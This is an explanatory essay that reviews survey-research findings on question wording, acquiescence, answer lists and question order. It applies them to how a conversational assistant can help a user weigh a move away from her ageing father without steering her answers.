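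Some survey evidence suggests that this would work. Schwarz and Hippler found that the range of an answer scale no longer affected people who were told that the study was a trial run to check whether the answer options were suitable. These data were unpublished, so they offer only weak support. An explanation can also lead people to infer something unintended. If the assistant says, unprompted, "I'm not suggesting that you should stay," Ana may wonder why it said so.

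### Predictions for an assistant

Schwarz's account predicts that users will read an assistant's questions as veiled advice, and will do so more when they think it is knowledgeable or that it is familiar with them. To test this, researchers could have an assistant ask people facing a choice like Ana's, all in the same words, how their father would cope. The researchers would tell a random third of participants that the assistant chose the question after reading what they had written, tell another third that it came at random from a list, and tell the rest nothing about its origin. Everyone would then say what they thought the assistant would recommend and which way they were leaning. Within the first group, the researchers could also vary whether the assistant appears to be an expert on ageing and whether it appears to remember earlier conversations.

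People who believe the assistant chose the question should be more likely to think the assistant favours staying, and should lean further towards staying themselves. If all three groups give the same answers, people are probably not inferring anything from why the assistant asked. The group with the random question will still have thought about their fathers, so comparing them with people who weren't asked about theirs would show how much of the effect comes from retrieval alone.

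## How do loaded words and agree-or-disagree questions change answers?

After Ana has written several messages about her father, the assistant might sum up by asking, "So family comes first for you, is that right?" This is a one-sided statement because it presents one position and asks only whether she accepts it. A single word can also influence her. In "Would you abandon your father for a pay rise?", the loaded term "abandon" adds a judgment to the fact of moving away. "How will you cope with the guilt?" contains a presupposition, because anything she says about coping accepts that she will feel guilty.

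One sentence can contain all of these, but they affect answers for different reasons, so rewording it to remove one may leave the others.

### Forbidding and not allowing

In a split-ballot experiment Donald Rugg published in 1941, interviewers asked half the sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. Kathy Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* reports that 75% would not allow such speeches but only 54% would forbid them. Not allowing something means forbidding it, so the two figures should match. The gap implies that at least 21% of people would have said no to whichever question they were asked.

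According to Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, Rugg thought the word "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more obvious. Hippler and Schwarz, in *Not forbidding isn't allowing* (1986), attributed the gap to people who don't much care either way. These people say no to both questions because they don't want to ban the thing or endorse it by saying "allow". Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported this explanation.

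We can picture each person's attitude to the speeches as a point on a line from firmly against to firmly in favour. In Rugg's figures, 54% were far enough towards the "against" end to say "forbid", 25% were far enough towards the other end to say "allow", and the remaining 21% were in between. The verb changes how strong an opinion has to be for someone to answer yes, even if the opinion stays the same.

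Bregje Holleman's work supports this reading. In *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, Holleman (1999) asked whether the choice between "forbid" and "allow" affects the attitude people retrieve or only how they turn it into an answer. By the time of *The Meanings of 'Yes' and 'No'* (Holleman 2006), the experiments pointed to an effect only on how people turn the attitude into an answer. In *Answering attitudinal questions*, Chessa and Holleman (2007) timed people's answers to questions about medical and ethical issues. They fitted a mathematical model to the "allow" answers, tested it on the "forbid" answers, and concluded that people use a higher threshold when the question says "forbid".

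Holleman's ten experiments in 2006 also showed that the harshness of "forbid" is only part of the explanation. Answers to "allow" questions are vaguer, so two people who both say "no, don't allow it" may have quite different views.

An assistant could run into the same problem with "Would it be wrong to leave your father?" and "Would it be all right to leave your father?" If Ana is torn, she may answer no to both. The assistant would conclude that she feels free to go if it asked only the first question, or bound to stay if it asked only the second.

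The size of the forbid/allow effect is hard to predict. Holleman's meta-analysis *Wording Effects in Survey Research* (1999) covered experiments since 1940 and found a large average effect that varied greatly between questions. In the 1989 General Social Survey, for example, 32% of respondents would not allow marriages between black and white people, while 19% would forbid them. For a speech by an admitted communist, the figures were 35% and 34%. Culture may matter too. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) attributes differences in the effect of the word "freedom" to cultural values.

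### Welfare and help for the poor

The General Social Survey also asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on a list of things. In 1984, it asked some people about "welfare" and others about "assistance to the poor". "Too little" was the answer of 24.4% of those asked about welfare and 63.2% of those asked about assistance to the poor (Smith and Son, 2019, *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018*). In 2018, the figures were 23.6% and 73.2%.

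The 1984 result also appears in other surveys. Smith (1987), in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, compared polls by several organisations going back to 1968 and found an average gap of 39 percentage points.

This gap probably arose because people were judging different things. Someone who hears "the poor" may think of people in need, while someone who hears "welfare" may think of a government programme and how it spends money. The same person could sincerely want more help for people in need and less money for the programme. A changed threshold does not explain the gap well, because both groups chose from the same three answers and "too little" is no harsher when said about welfare than about the poor.

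Smith tested whether "welfare" works as a code word for race, as some researchers had argued. Support for spending was about equally related to racial attitudes under either name, so racial associations could not explain the gap. He thought waste and bureaucracy were more likely explanations. People who opposed more welfare spending tended to say their own taxes were too high, while people who opposed more spending on the poor were slightly less likely than others to say so. This evidence is rather thin, because the link between welfare and taxes disappeared in 1985 and the surveys had no direct questions about waste.

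In a more recent experiment from June 2024, the polling company YouGov asked about 1,100 Americans a series of questions, using the word "welfare" for a random half and "assistance" for the other half. It found no significant difference between their answers. With about 550 people in each half, the poll could have missed a gap of about five points, but it would have detected a gap of 39 points.

The wording probably explains the different result. The question in YouGov's *Government Welfare* (2024) asked whether the government gives too much, the right amount or not enough to specific groups, such as immigrants, students and people who are homeless. When a question specifies who gets the money, people have less reason to imagine who the recipients are. "Assistance" alone may also evoke less sympathy than the General Social Survey's "assistance to the poor".

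Phrases that promise a result also raise support. In 2018, 54.7% wanted more spent on "solving the problems of the big cities", compared with 21.7% for "assistance to big cities", and 69.3% wanted more spent on "halting the rising crime rate", compared with 54.0% for "law enforcement". Smith and Son suggest that people like the promised outcome, whether or not the money would achieve it.

An assistant could easily do this to Ana. "Is it worth staying to keep your father safe?" and "Is it worth staying to see your father more often?" are both about staying, but the first implies that staying would keep him safe. It may not, because he could fall while she is at work. Ana could answer the two questions differently without having changed her mind. The assistant can avoid this by using her own words, or by naming what she would do ("staying within half an hour of him") and letting her say what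 she expects it to achieve.

There is some evidence that loaded wording also affects moral judgments, which are closer to what reflection questions are about. McDonald and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described the same thing in positive or negative terms, such as lives saved or lives lost. When different people read the two versions, their judgments differed by half a standard deviation on average. If judgments follow a bell curve, a person in the middle of one group would be more extreme than about 69% of the other. The researchers also found signs that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished, so the true average is probably smaller.

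### Statements that argue for themselves

In another experiment, YouGov divided a British sample into three random groups and asked about leaving the European Convention on Human Rights. It asked the first group whether they agreed that the UK should leave "so that it can better control who comes in and out of the country". It asked the second whether they agreed that the UK should remain "so that everyone can enjoy strict legal protection of their fundamental human rights". The third group answered a neutral question about whether the UK should withdraw or stay.

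| Question | For leaving | For staying | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement for leaving | 38% | 41% | 21% |
| Statement for staying | 21% | 61% | 18% |
| Neutral question | 20% | 48% | 32% |

The statement for leaving raised support for leaving by 18 points, and the statement for staying raised support for staying by 13. Compared with the neutral question, the statement for staying left the share for leaving almost unchanged, but the share giving neither answer (the last column, calculated as the remainder) fell by 14 points. The statement for leaving also drew some people away from staying. A one-sided statement therefore seems to gain much of its extra support from people who would otherwise not have taken a side, and those are the people most likely to want an assistant's help with a decision.

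The experiment cannot show how much of the change came from the format, because each statement also gave a reason. The statements presupposed that these reasons were true. Someone who disagrees that the UK should leave "so that it can better control who comes in" rejects leaving, but does not dispute that leaving would bring better control.

A question presupposes a claim if answering no still accepts that claim. If the assistant asks, "Will the guilt of leaving your father fade after a few months?", Ana accepts that she will feel guilty whether she says yes or no. If it asks, "So family comes first for you, is that right?", she can at least say no to the main claim. A presupposition is therefore harder to correct than a one-sided statement, and the experiments on eyewitness questions described later suggest that it may affect memory as well as opinion.

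### Measuring the tendency to agree

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement or say yes whatever its content. Researchers measure it by giving opposite statements to random halves of a sample. Suppose 60% of one half agree that family should come before career, and 55% of the other half agree that it should not. The two figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of people would have agreed with either statement. If exactly 15% would, the apparent 60% majority for family is closer to a tie, with 45% consistently putting family first and 40% consistently not.

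The 15% is a minimum, because each person who rejects both statements offsets one who accepts both. The method can also miss an effect. In the experiment on the human rights convention, 38% agreed with leaving and 61% agreed with staying. These total 99%, so the calculation does not prove that anyone would have agreed with both. Yet both figures were well above those from the neutral question.

Douglas Jackson gave the same people two versions of a questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes, the original and one with every statement reversed. Someone who scored high on one should have scored low on the other, but the two scores had a high positive correlation. The original contained many truisms, and acquiescence is especially common with truisms such as "It is better to give than to receive". "Family comes first for you" is close to a truism, since few people want to say it doesn't.

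Acquiescence can also make false beliefs look more common than they are. In 2020, Seth Hill and Margaret Roberts asked Americans whether claims about the 2016 election were true or false. Some people read, for example, that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and others read that he had not. They compared the share who accepted the positive version with the share who rejected the negative one. Acquiescence raised the estimated number of believers in some conspiracy theories by more than half.

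Their first analysis found the largest effect among the least educated people, as earlier research would suggest. But a later team discovered that 14 of the 2,055 people in one wave had "−3105" recorded as their level of education. Once the team removed them, the effect was largest among people with postgraduate degrees. In August 2025, the team repeated the experiment on the original online panel and on another with better checks on who was answering. The original panel again showed more acquiescence among people who claimed postgraduate degrees. That pattern probably came from careless or dishonest respondents, because in the better panel acquiescence was unrelated to education, and more educated people were no less prone to it.

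The average effect was about 15 points in the original survey and 12 points in the repeat on the same panel, but only 5 points on the better panel. The 5-point figure is the most relevant to someone answering honestly, like Ana. But it comes from claims about the news, where people may be unsure of the facts, so it is only a rough guide to how people would answer statements about their own values.

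### Why people say yes

People may acquiesce out of politeness, since they usually try to be agreeable in conversation and contradicting someone takes more tact than saying yes. They may also defer to a questioner who they think knows more or has a higher status. A third explanation is satisficing, which means doing just enough work to give an acceptable answer. Herbert Simon coined the term, and Jon Krosnick applied it to survey questions. In strong satisficing, people agree without searching their memory or making a judgment. In weak satisficing, they search their memory mainly for reasons why the statement might be true, and stop once they find one.

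The evidence does not settle which of these explanations is right. Some studies have found more acquiescence among people of lower social status, which would fit the deference explanation, but several others have not. The fall from 12 points to 5 between the two panels suggests that a lack of effort explains much of the effect in cheap online surveys. That leaves 5 points unexplained, some of which could come from politeness or weak satisficing.

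For Ana, strong satisficing should matter least, because she came to the assistant for help with her own decision. Weak satisficing is a bigger worry. When the assistant suggests that family comes first, she may recall driving to the hospital after her father's fall and say yes. If it had suggested that her career comes first, she might have recalled the weekends she spent working and also said yes. She would be sincere and thoughtful either way, but she would have looked only for evidence that supported the assistant's suggestion.

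How readily a user defers to an assistant depends on what she thinks it has noticed about her. It has just read everything she wrote, so she may take its summary as a finding about her. She may also feel that it would be rude to contradict the assistant, even though it is a machine, because it has just spent several messages responding to her.

### A better way to sum up

Survey designers often mix positive and negative statements so that acquiescence cancels out in the totals. But someone who agrees with every statement then gets a middle score, as though she held a moderate view. So although mixing statements can correct an average, an assistant can't use it to learn what Ana values.

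A better solution is to state both sides in the question. The 2020 American National Election Studies, for example, listed two opposing claims and asked which was more likely to be true. Only mentioning the possibility of disagreement helps less. When YouGov asked people in Britain whether they agreed that the government was not doing enough to help Ukraine, 22% agreed. When the question said "agree or disagree", 24% agreed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When YouGov instead asked whether the government was doing too little, too much or about the right amount, 17% said too little. YouGov attributes this fall to acquiescence, but the last question also offered a middle answer, which probably attracted some people who would otherwise have agreed.

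Direct questions also save the person a step. To say whether she agrees that family comes first, Ana has to work out how important family is to her and then turn that into a yes or a no. If the assistant asks, "How important is living near your father in this decision?", she only has to make the first judgment. The assistant can then ask, "And how important is the work itself?" and compare the two answers without suggesting a ranking.

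Adding "or are you not sure?" may not be enough to make up for a one-sided statement. In the better panel of the 2025 experiment, the difference between positive and negative wording was, if anything, larger when people could answer "Not sure".

The assistant's original summary, "So family comes first for you, is that right?", has other faults besides inviting a yes. "Family" is broader and warmer than what Ana mentioned, which was her father's frailty, so it may change what she is judging. "Comes first" also presupposes that she has a ranking. The assistant could say instead:

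"You've told me that your father is growing frail and that the new job pays better. I don't know yet how much each of those matters to you. Does one matter more, do they matter about equally, or is something else more important?"

This keeps the useful part of a summary, because Ana can correct any facts the assistant has misunderstood, and it leaves the judgment about her values to her. The list of possible answers could also influence what she says, so if she has said little so far, "How would you describe what matters to you here?" might be better.

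### Confirming a wrong summary

This research predicts that users will agree too often with an assistant's summaries of their values, even when the summaries are wrong. In the dialogues in *Why This and Not That?*, people seldom disputed the assistant's observations about them. This is consistent with the prediction, but the assistant may have been right. To find out whether people also accept wrong summaries, researchers need to test some that they know to be wrong.

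Researchers could ask people facing a real choice to rank what matters to them, then have them discuss the choice a few days later with an assistant that has not seen the ranking. At the end of the discussion, the researchers would randomly split participants into three equal groups. The first group would get a summary that matches their ranking, and the second would get one that swaps their top two items. Both summaries would end with "is that right?" The third group would instead get a balanced question about their top two items.

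Suppose, with invented figures, that 85% of people confirm the matching summary and 35% confirm the reversed one. These add up to 120%, so at least 20% would have confirmed whichever summary they were shown. Some people may have changed their minds since making the ranking, and the balanced question would show how many. If 12% of the people asked that question now put the two items in the reverse order, the wording of the reversed summary added about 23 points to its confirmation rate. If instead only about 12% confirmed the reversed summary, matching the balanced question, the prediction would be wrong. A later section describes a related finding about respondents who confirmed a chatbot's wrong coding of their survey answers.

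The researchers would also have to decide what counts as confirmation, because people often reply "I suppose so" or "yes, but it's complicated", and an assistant that records either as a yes would introduce another error. The effect should be smallest for people who have held the same ranking for years and largest for those who had to work it out when the researchers first asked. If deference is part of the cause, the effect should also grow when the assistant presents itself as an expert. If people have been looking only for reasons in favour, it should shrink when the assistant first asks for a reason against its own summary.

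## What changes when a question comes with a list of answers?

An assistant can ask Ana "What matters to you here?" and let her type any answer, or it can ask "Is this more about money, career or family?" and show three buttons. The buttons are quicker and seem to lose little, since most reasons for taking or refusing a job relate to one of the three.

Experiments that compare the open and closed versions of a question show that a list of answers changes which answers people think of and which they consider worth giving. Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response Alternatives*, describe how survey researchers tend to assume that a list only lets people report an opinion they already have, and so does harm only if it leaves no room for the true answer.

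### What people want in a job

In the 1970s, Schuman and Presser asked people what they would most prefer in a job. One group answered in their own words, and another chose from a card with five answers. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, report these results:

| Most preferred in a job | Chosen from the card | Given in people's own words |
|---|---|---|
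| Important work, a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% (coded as "stimulating work") |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% (coded as "opportunity for promotion") |
| High income | 12.4% | Almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | Almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | Somewhat lower |
| Satisfaction, liking the job | Not on the card | 17.0% |
| Pleasant or enjoyable work | Not on the card | 15.4% |
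| Work conditions | Not on the card | 14.9% |

Nearly 60% of the answers to the open question were not among the five on the card, but 99% of the people who saw the card chose one of those five.

Listing an answer on the card did not always make more people choose it. Income and security stayed about the same, while accomplishment gained 38 points and advancement gained 15. Many people who would have said they wanted to enjoy their work probably chose accomplishment as the closest option. A researcher who saw only the closed-question results would conclude that six people in ten want above all to do something important, when many of them may just want to like their job.

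The card also changed the apparent differences between groups. In the closed version, men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement, but in the open version they were not.

Schuman and Presser's first list may have been poor, so they repeated the experiment twice with a new one based on people's answers to the open version. The new list still covered only 58% of the open answers, and the two versions still gave different results.

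### Does "other" solve the problem?

The card had no "other" option, but an experiment that Schuman and Jacqueline Scott published in 1987 did include one. They asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. The closed version of the question listed four problems that people rarely named (the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion and pollution) and told people they could name a different one. About 2% of people who got the open version named any of the four, but 60% of those who got the closed version chose one. The share who answered "the quality of public schools" was about 1% with the open version and 32% with the closed version.

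The invitation to name something else had some effect, since roughly 40% of the people who heard the list did so. But the list was deliberately odd, and almost everyone who answered in their own words gave an answer that wasn't on it.

People use "other" less when the list looks sensible. Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire design* (2020) reports that, after the 2008 presidential election, interviewers asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Among those who heard five issues and could volunteer another, 58% chose the economy and 8% named an unlisted issue. Among those who heard no list, 35% named the economy and 43% named an issue outside the five. Schwarz and Hippler also conclude from earlier research that people are unlikely to report an opinion the list omits, even when "other" is an option.

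When an assistant offers a list of answers, a plausible list is therefore in one respect riskier than a silly one. If the buttons said "weather, parking or tax", Ana would type her own answer. "Money, career or family" looks complete, so she has less reason to check whether anything is missing.

### Three things a list does

A list reminds people of answers they might not think of on their own, because recognising an answer is easier than recalling one. Dewey's *Other Problems with Polls* describes another of Schuman and Presser's experiments, in which people said what was most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. When "to think for themselves" was on a list, 61.5% chose it, but only 4.6% gave that answer when the question was open. Dewey also reports that people seldom named the invention of the computer as an important event of the twentieth century, but a high percentage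 chose it from a list.

A list also shows people which answers count. Ana may not know whether "I'm bored with this town" is the kind of reason the assistant is asking for. An open question leaves her to decide, but the three buttons suggest that it isn't. Schuman used the term "question constraint" for people's assumption that they have to work within the answers offered.

Finally, a list sets how detailed the answers are. In reply to an open question, Ana might say that she wants to be close enough to drive over if her father falls. If she chooses a button labelled "family" instead, the assistant learns much less.

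Ana would have no reason to object if a list gave her a useful reminder, but it could also make her drop a reason she had already thought of, perhaps without her noticing. Schuman and Scott's figures don't show how often each of these happened. Some people who chose public schools may have realised that schools worried them most. Others may have had unemployment in mind and put it aside because the interviewer hadn't mentioned it.

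### First on the screen, last over the phone

The order of the answers matters too. People tend to favor earlier answers when they read a list and later ones when they hear it. In 1984, the General Social Survey showed people a card with 13 qualities a child might have and asked them to choose the three most desirable. About 900 people saw the qualities in the usual order and about 450 saw them reversed. The share who chose honesty was 65.7% when it was third on the card and 48.4% when it was third from the end. The share who chose good manners fell from 26.4% when it was listed first to 10.1% when it was listed last.

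The people who saw the usual order were better educated, so the split was not perfectly random, but the researchers thought this had probably made the effect look smaller. When the same people then chose the three least important qualities, the order hardly mattered. By then they knew the list, and it was three items shorter.

When interviewers read out two possible answers over the phone, people are slightly more likely to choose the last one. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) combined 548 experiments from Gallup's telephone surveys. In each experiment, half the sample heard the answers in one order and half heard them in reverse. On average, an answer gained 2.19 percentage points when it was read last. The last answer had a statistically significant advantage in 19.2% of the experiments, and the first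 answer did in 1.8%.

Satisficing, or settling for the first acceptable answer, could explain both patterns. When people read the answers on a card, they start at the top, and they are still thinking about the earlier answers when they reach the later ones. On the phone, each new answer interrupts their thinking about the one before, so they can consider only the last without interruption. In the Gallup experiments, the effect was larger when the question was hard to follow, when the answers were complete sentences, and when people had already answered many questions.

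"Money, career or family" is short and easy, so the order of the answers should have an effect closer to 2 points than to 17. People would choose money slightly more often if they read the list on a screen, and family slightly more often if an assistant spoke it. Developers can shuffle the buttons so that no answer gains an advantage across all users, though each user still sees one order. Leaving out an answer is a bigger problem, which shuffling doesn't fix.

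### What open questions miss

Open questions have their own faults. In keeping with the maxim of quantity, people seldom mention what seems obvious. If Ana doesn't say that she loves her father, the assistant shouldn't conclude that love plays no part in her decision. The 4.6% who volunteered "to think for themselves" may be low partly because some parents took independent thinking for granted and others said something similar in words that the coders put in another category. Kalton and Schuman also report indirect evidence that closed questions, when researchers build the list properly, sometimes show more accurately how people differ.

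Open questions may also favour articulate people. According to Schwarz and Hippler, more people fail to answer a question when it is open, particularly less educated people. *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* (Geer, 1988) disputes the usual explanation that these people can't put their answers into words. Almost everyone in the American surveys Geer analysed answered the open questions, and the few who didn't seemed uninterested in the topic rather than unable to reply. A later experiment, reported in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991), found that open answers, on balance, reflect people's important concerns.

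Geer's results make it unlikely that an open question would leave many users with nothing to say, but they are less reassuring about how much people say. A fluent user may type five reasons and another user only one. The assistant will then have much more to work with from the fluent user, even if their lives are equally complicated.

An open question also sets a topic. Schuman and Presser's open version asked what people want in a job. If an assistant asks Ana the same thing, she can give any answer about jobs, but the conversation no longer includes her father. "What matters to you here?" is much broader, but it still frames the decision around what matters to her. If she has been wondering what her father wants, she may not mention it.

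### Letting people write the list

Questionnaire designers often combine the two formats. Pew Research Center recommends asking an open question in a pilot study and then using the most common answers as the list. This removes answers that only the researcher would have thought of. But Schuman and Presser made their second list in much this way, and it still left out what a large minority would say.

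A wiki survey lets respondents add answers to the list while the survey is running. Salganik, in *Wiki surveys*, describes one that he and Karen Levy ran with the New York City Mayor's Office in 2010. The office supplied 25 ideas for making the city greener. Visitors saw two ideas at a time and chose the one they thought was better. They could also submit new ideas, and the office added the ones it approved to the voting. Over about four months, 1,436 people cast votes and contributed 464 new ideas. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from participants.

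A fixed list of 25 would have missed most of the ideas people ended up preferring, though this does not show that participants had better ideas than the officials. If the office approved even half of the new ideas, the approved ones made up about 90% of the pool, so eight out of ten is roughly what chance would produce.

Unlike either method, an assistant can build a list for one person. Suppose it asks Ana "What matters to you here?" and she writes: "I've had a dull year at work and I'm bored with this town. But Dad fell last winter, and I promised Mum I'd look after him. I'd miss him, too." The table shows what would have happened to each reason if the assistant had offered the three buttons instead.

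| Ana's reason | Nearest button | What the button loses |
|---|---|---|
| A dull year at work | Career | Whether she wants promotion or just more interesting work |
| Boredom with the town | None | The whole reason |
| Her father's fall | Family | That the worry is about his safety |
| Her promise to her mother | Family | That she feels bound by it, whatever her father needs |
| Missing her father | Family | That it concerns her own happiness as well as his |

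The three reasons under "family" may call for different solutions. A carer might make Ana's father safer but wouldn't stop her missing him. Frequent visits might help with that but might not fulfil her promise. If Ana taps "family", the assistant can't tell which problem she is trying to solve. And if boredom with the town is her strongest reason, she might be happier in a new city with a different job, or in a village half an hour from her father, but neither possibility will come up.

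A list built from her own words could read: "You've mentioned a dull year at work, being bored with the town, your father's fall, your promise to your mother, and missing him. Does one of these weigh most, or is there something you haven't mentioned yet?" The list keeps her reasons separate and gives her something to react to, which is easier than starting from nothing.

Ana's own list will have gaps too. She told the assistant earlier that the new job pays better, but her answer to the open question doesn't mention money. She may not care much about it, or she may think she has already covered it. The assistant can ask which. It could also add one or two reasons that other people in her position often give, such as what the parent wants, and say where they come from. It should do this only after she has answered, because once she has seen a list, the assistant can no longer find out what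 she would have said without it.

### Predictions for an assistant

When an assistant offers answers to tap, users will probably choose mostly from those answers and seldom add a missing reason, even if there is a "something else" button. The effect may be stronger than in telephone surveys, where naming another answer takes only a few spoken words. Ana would have to open a text box and type, while the other buttons take one tap. But she cares about this decision more than most people care about a pollster's question, so she may make the effort.

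To test the prediction, researchers could ask people facing a real choice to write down what matters most to them. A few days later, an assistant would discuss the choice with them, and the researchers would randomly assign each person to one of three versions of its question:

- The assistant asks what matters most, and the person types a reply.
- It offers three buttons that leave out the person's main reason, plus "something else", which opens a text box.
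- It mentions the same three answers in its message, but the person types a reply.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of people in the first group name their original main reason again, compared with 25% of those who get the buttons, a drop of 45 points. If people who only read the three answers also name their original reason about 25% of the time, reading the answers was enough to cause the drop, and the buttons themselves made little difference. If that group stays near 70%, the button format caused the drop. The prediction would fail if people typed their main reason under "something else" about as often as the first group named it.

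Afterwards, the researchers could show everyone in the button group what they wrote a few days earlier. Some will say that the buttons reminded them of something more important. Others will say that their main reason hasn't changed and that they would have liked to discuss it. Only these people have good reason to complain about the list.

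## How does one question change the answer to the next?

An assistant that words each question fairly still has to decide which to ask first. In 1948, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters in to send news home. When this question came first, 37% said yes, compared with 73% when it came after a question about whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters.

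Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980. Smith, in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, gives their results in enough detail to work out the answers to both questions in both orders. (The column headings in Smith's table seem to be swapped, so these figures follow the text.)

| Question | Year | Yes when asked first | Yes when asked second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit Communist reporters to the United States? | 1948 | 37% | 73% |
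| Admit Communist reporters to the United States? | 1980 | 57% | 76% |
| Admit American reporters to Russia? | 1980 | 83% | 66% |

The usual explanation is a norm of evenhandedness, meaning that people feel they should treat two comparable parties alike once both have come up. People asked only about Communist reporters think about Communists, but those who have just said that Russia should admit American reporters would find it awkward to refuse Communist reporters the same right.

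The norm can lead people to answer yes or no to the second question, depending on how they answered the first. In 1980, 125 of the 141 people who first said that Russia should admit American reporters then said that the United States should admit Communist ones. Of the 74 who first said that the United States should refuse Communist reporters, 58 then said that Russia should refuse American ones.

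Other pairs of rivals show the same pattern. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1947 poll about contributions to political campaigns. When the question about labour unions came first, 23% of respondents would let unions contribute, compared with 16% when it followed the question about businesses. Support for letting businesses contribute was 14% when that question came first and 24% when it came second. Stark and colleagues repeated the experiment in several countries. They say such an effect occurs only when people accept that the two parties deserve equal treatment, normally favour one of them, and don't think to compare them until the later question.

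If the assistant asks Ana whether she ought to stay near her father, she may think only of him. The assistant could first ask, "If you had a brother and he got this offer, would you expect him to turn it down?" That question should change her answer only if she would normally ask more or less of herself than of a brother, believes the same rule should apply to both, and hasn't already made the comparison.

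### Assimilation, contrast and subtraction

Researchers call it assimilation when an answer moves towards the one before it. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) describes a Gallup poll of 1,002 people from September 1997. Half were asked whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and then the same question about his vice-president, Al Gore. The other half were asked about Gore first. Clinton was called honest by 50% of those asked about him first and 57% of those asked about him second. For Gore, the figures were 68% and 60%. The gap between the two men was therefore 18 points when each came first and 3 points when each came second.

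Contrast occurs when the answer to one question moves away from the answer to the question before it. A 1995 Gallup poll asked whether two Republicans, Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, were honest. Among people who answered yes or no, 48% called Gingrich honest when he came first and 41% when he came after Dole. Dole rose slightly, from 69% when he came first to 71% when he came after Gingrich. The gap between them was therefore 21 points when each came first and 30 points when each came second.

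Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless argue that the direction of the effect depends on whether people count the earlier subject as part of what they are now judging. In their research, people who had first thought about scandal-ridden politicians trusted politicians in general less, but trusted particular other politicians more. The scandal-ridden politicians counted as part of "politicians in general" and so lowered trust in the group, while other individual politicians seemed more trustworthy by comparison.

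A question about her father's fall could affect Ana's next answer either way. If the assistant next asks how she feels about her life in the town, the fall is part of that life and makes it look worse. If it next asks how much she would miss her friends there, losing touch with them may seem trivial compared with the fall.

Subtraction happens when people leave something out of a general answer because they have already covered it, as some people seem to have done with their marriages when they rated their lives. In an experiment that Kalton and Schuman describe, 34% of people said that driving standards in general had fallen, but only 27% did when a question about younger drivers came first. The order affected only people aged 45 or older. Kalton and Schuman suggest that these people may have already judged younger drivers in the first answer, and so judged only other drivers in the second.

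These explanations can be hard to tell apart. In 1979, Schuman and Presser asked whether a married woman who wanted no more children should be able to have a legal abortion. 61% said yes when this question came first, compared with 48% when it followed a question about a pregnancy with a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. Answers to the question about the defect hardly changed with the order.

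Support for abortion when a woman wants no more children fell when people were first asked about abortion for a birth defect. One explanation is subtraction, in which people who had already answered about birth defects took the later question to be about other reasons for not wanting a child. Another is contrast, in which wanting no more children seemed a weak reason beside a serious defect. When George Bishop and colleagues asked people to explain their answers to the question about wanting no more children, nobody mentioned birth defects, which counts against subtraction. Smith found that support fell by 13 points both among people who accepted abortion for a birth defect and among those who didn't. Subtraction can't easily explain the fall in the second group, because they hadn't accepted birth defects as a reason in the first place, but that group had only about 50 people in each question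 order.

Smith also suggests that the earlier question changes how people understand the later one. After hearing about a serious defect, people realise that "wants no more children" means that there are no special circumstances. If so, even someone who opposes both kinds of abortion might answer the general question more strictly.

Kalton and Schuman report early results in which the effect seemed to disappear when unrelated questions separated the two related ones, but they wanted the result replicated. An assistant usually asks related questions one after another, so it would rarely benefit from such a gap.

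### The QQ equality

Most of these explanations came after the results. Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, tested a prediction precise enough to be clearly wrong. It holds that the share of people who give opposite answers to two yes-or-no questions is the same in both orders. For questions A and B:

p(A yes, then B no) + p(A no, then B yes) = p(B yes, then A no) + p(B no, then A yes)

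This is called the QQ (quantum question) equality because it follows from the mathematics of quantum physics. Using that mathematics to describe judgments does not require the brain to be a quantum device.

Here are the Clinton and Gore answers, leaving out people who did not say yes or no.

| Answers | Clinton first (447 people) | Gore first (432 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 48.99% | 56.25% |
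| Neither honest | 28.86% | 21.30% |
| Only Clinton honest | 4.47% | 2.55% |
| Only Gore honest | 17.67% | 19.91% |
| Opposite answers (the last two rows added) | 22.14% | 22.46% |

Asking about Gore first raised the share who called both men honest by about 7 points and lowered the share who called neither honest by about 8, but the share who gave opposite answers differed by only 0.3 points between the two question orders. The match is this close partly by luck, since the standard error of the difference is about 3 points. More convincing evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested the equality on 70 national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 people, and on two laboratory experiments, and found strong support for it.

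The equality comes from a model that represents a person's opinion as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction. The closer the arrow is to an answer's direction, the more likely the person is to give that answer. Giving an answer turns the arrow to that answer's direction, and this new direction determines how likely the person is to give each answer to the next question.

In the simplest version, "yes" and "no" to the question about Clinton are at right angles, and so are "yes" and "no" to the question about Gore. The Gore pair is turned by some angle φ from the Clinton pair. Someone who has just answered one question gives the opposite answer to the other with probability sin²φ, so the share of opposite answers is sin²φ whichever question comes first. An angle of about 28 degrees gives the 22% in the table.

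This version is too simple for the real data. It implies that people who called Clinton honest and people who didn't would give the opposite answer about Gore at the same rate, but the rates were 8% and 38%, respectively. Wang and Busemeyer prove that the equality also holds in models with more dimensions, which don't require these rates to match.

The equality is a demanding test because it has no adjustable numbers. In ordinary probability theory, "Clinton is honest and Gore is not" is the same event whichever question comes first, so order should make no difference. If a theorist adds question order as an extra factor, the theory allows almost any result, including results that break the equality.

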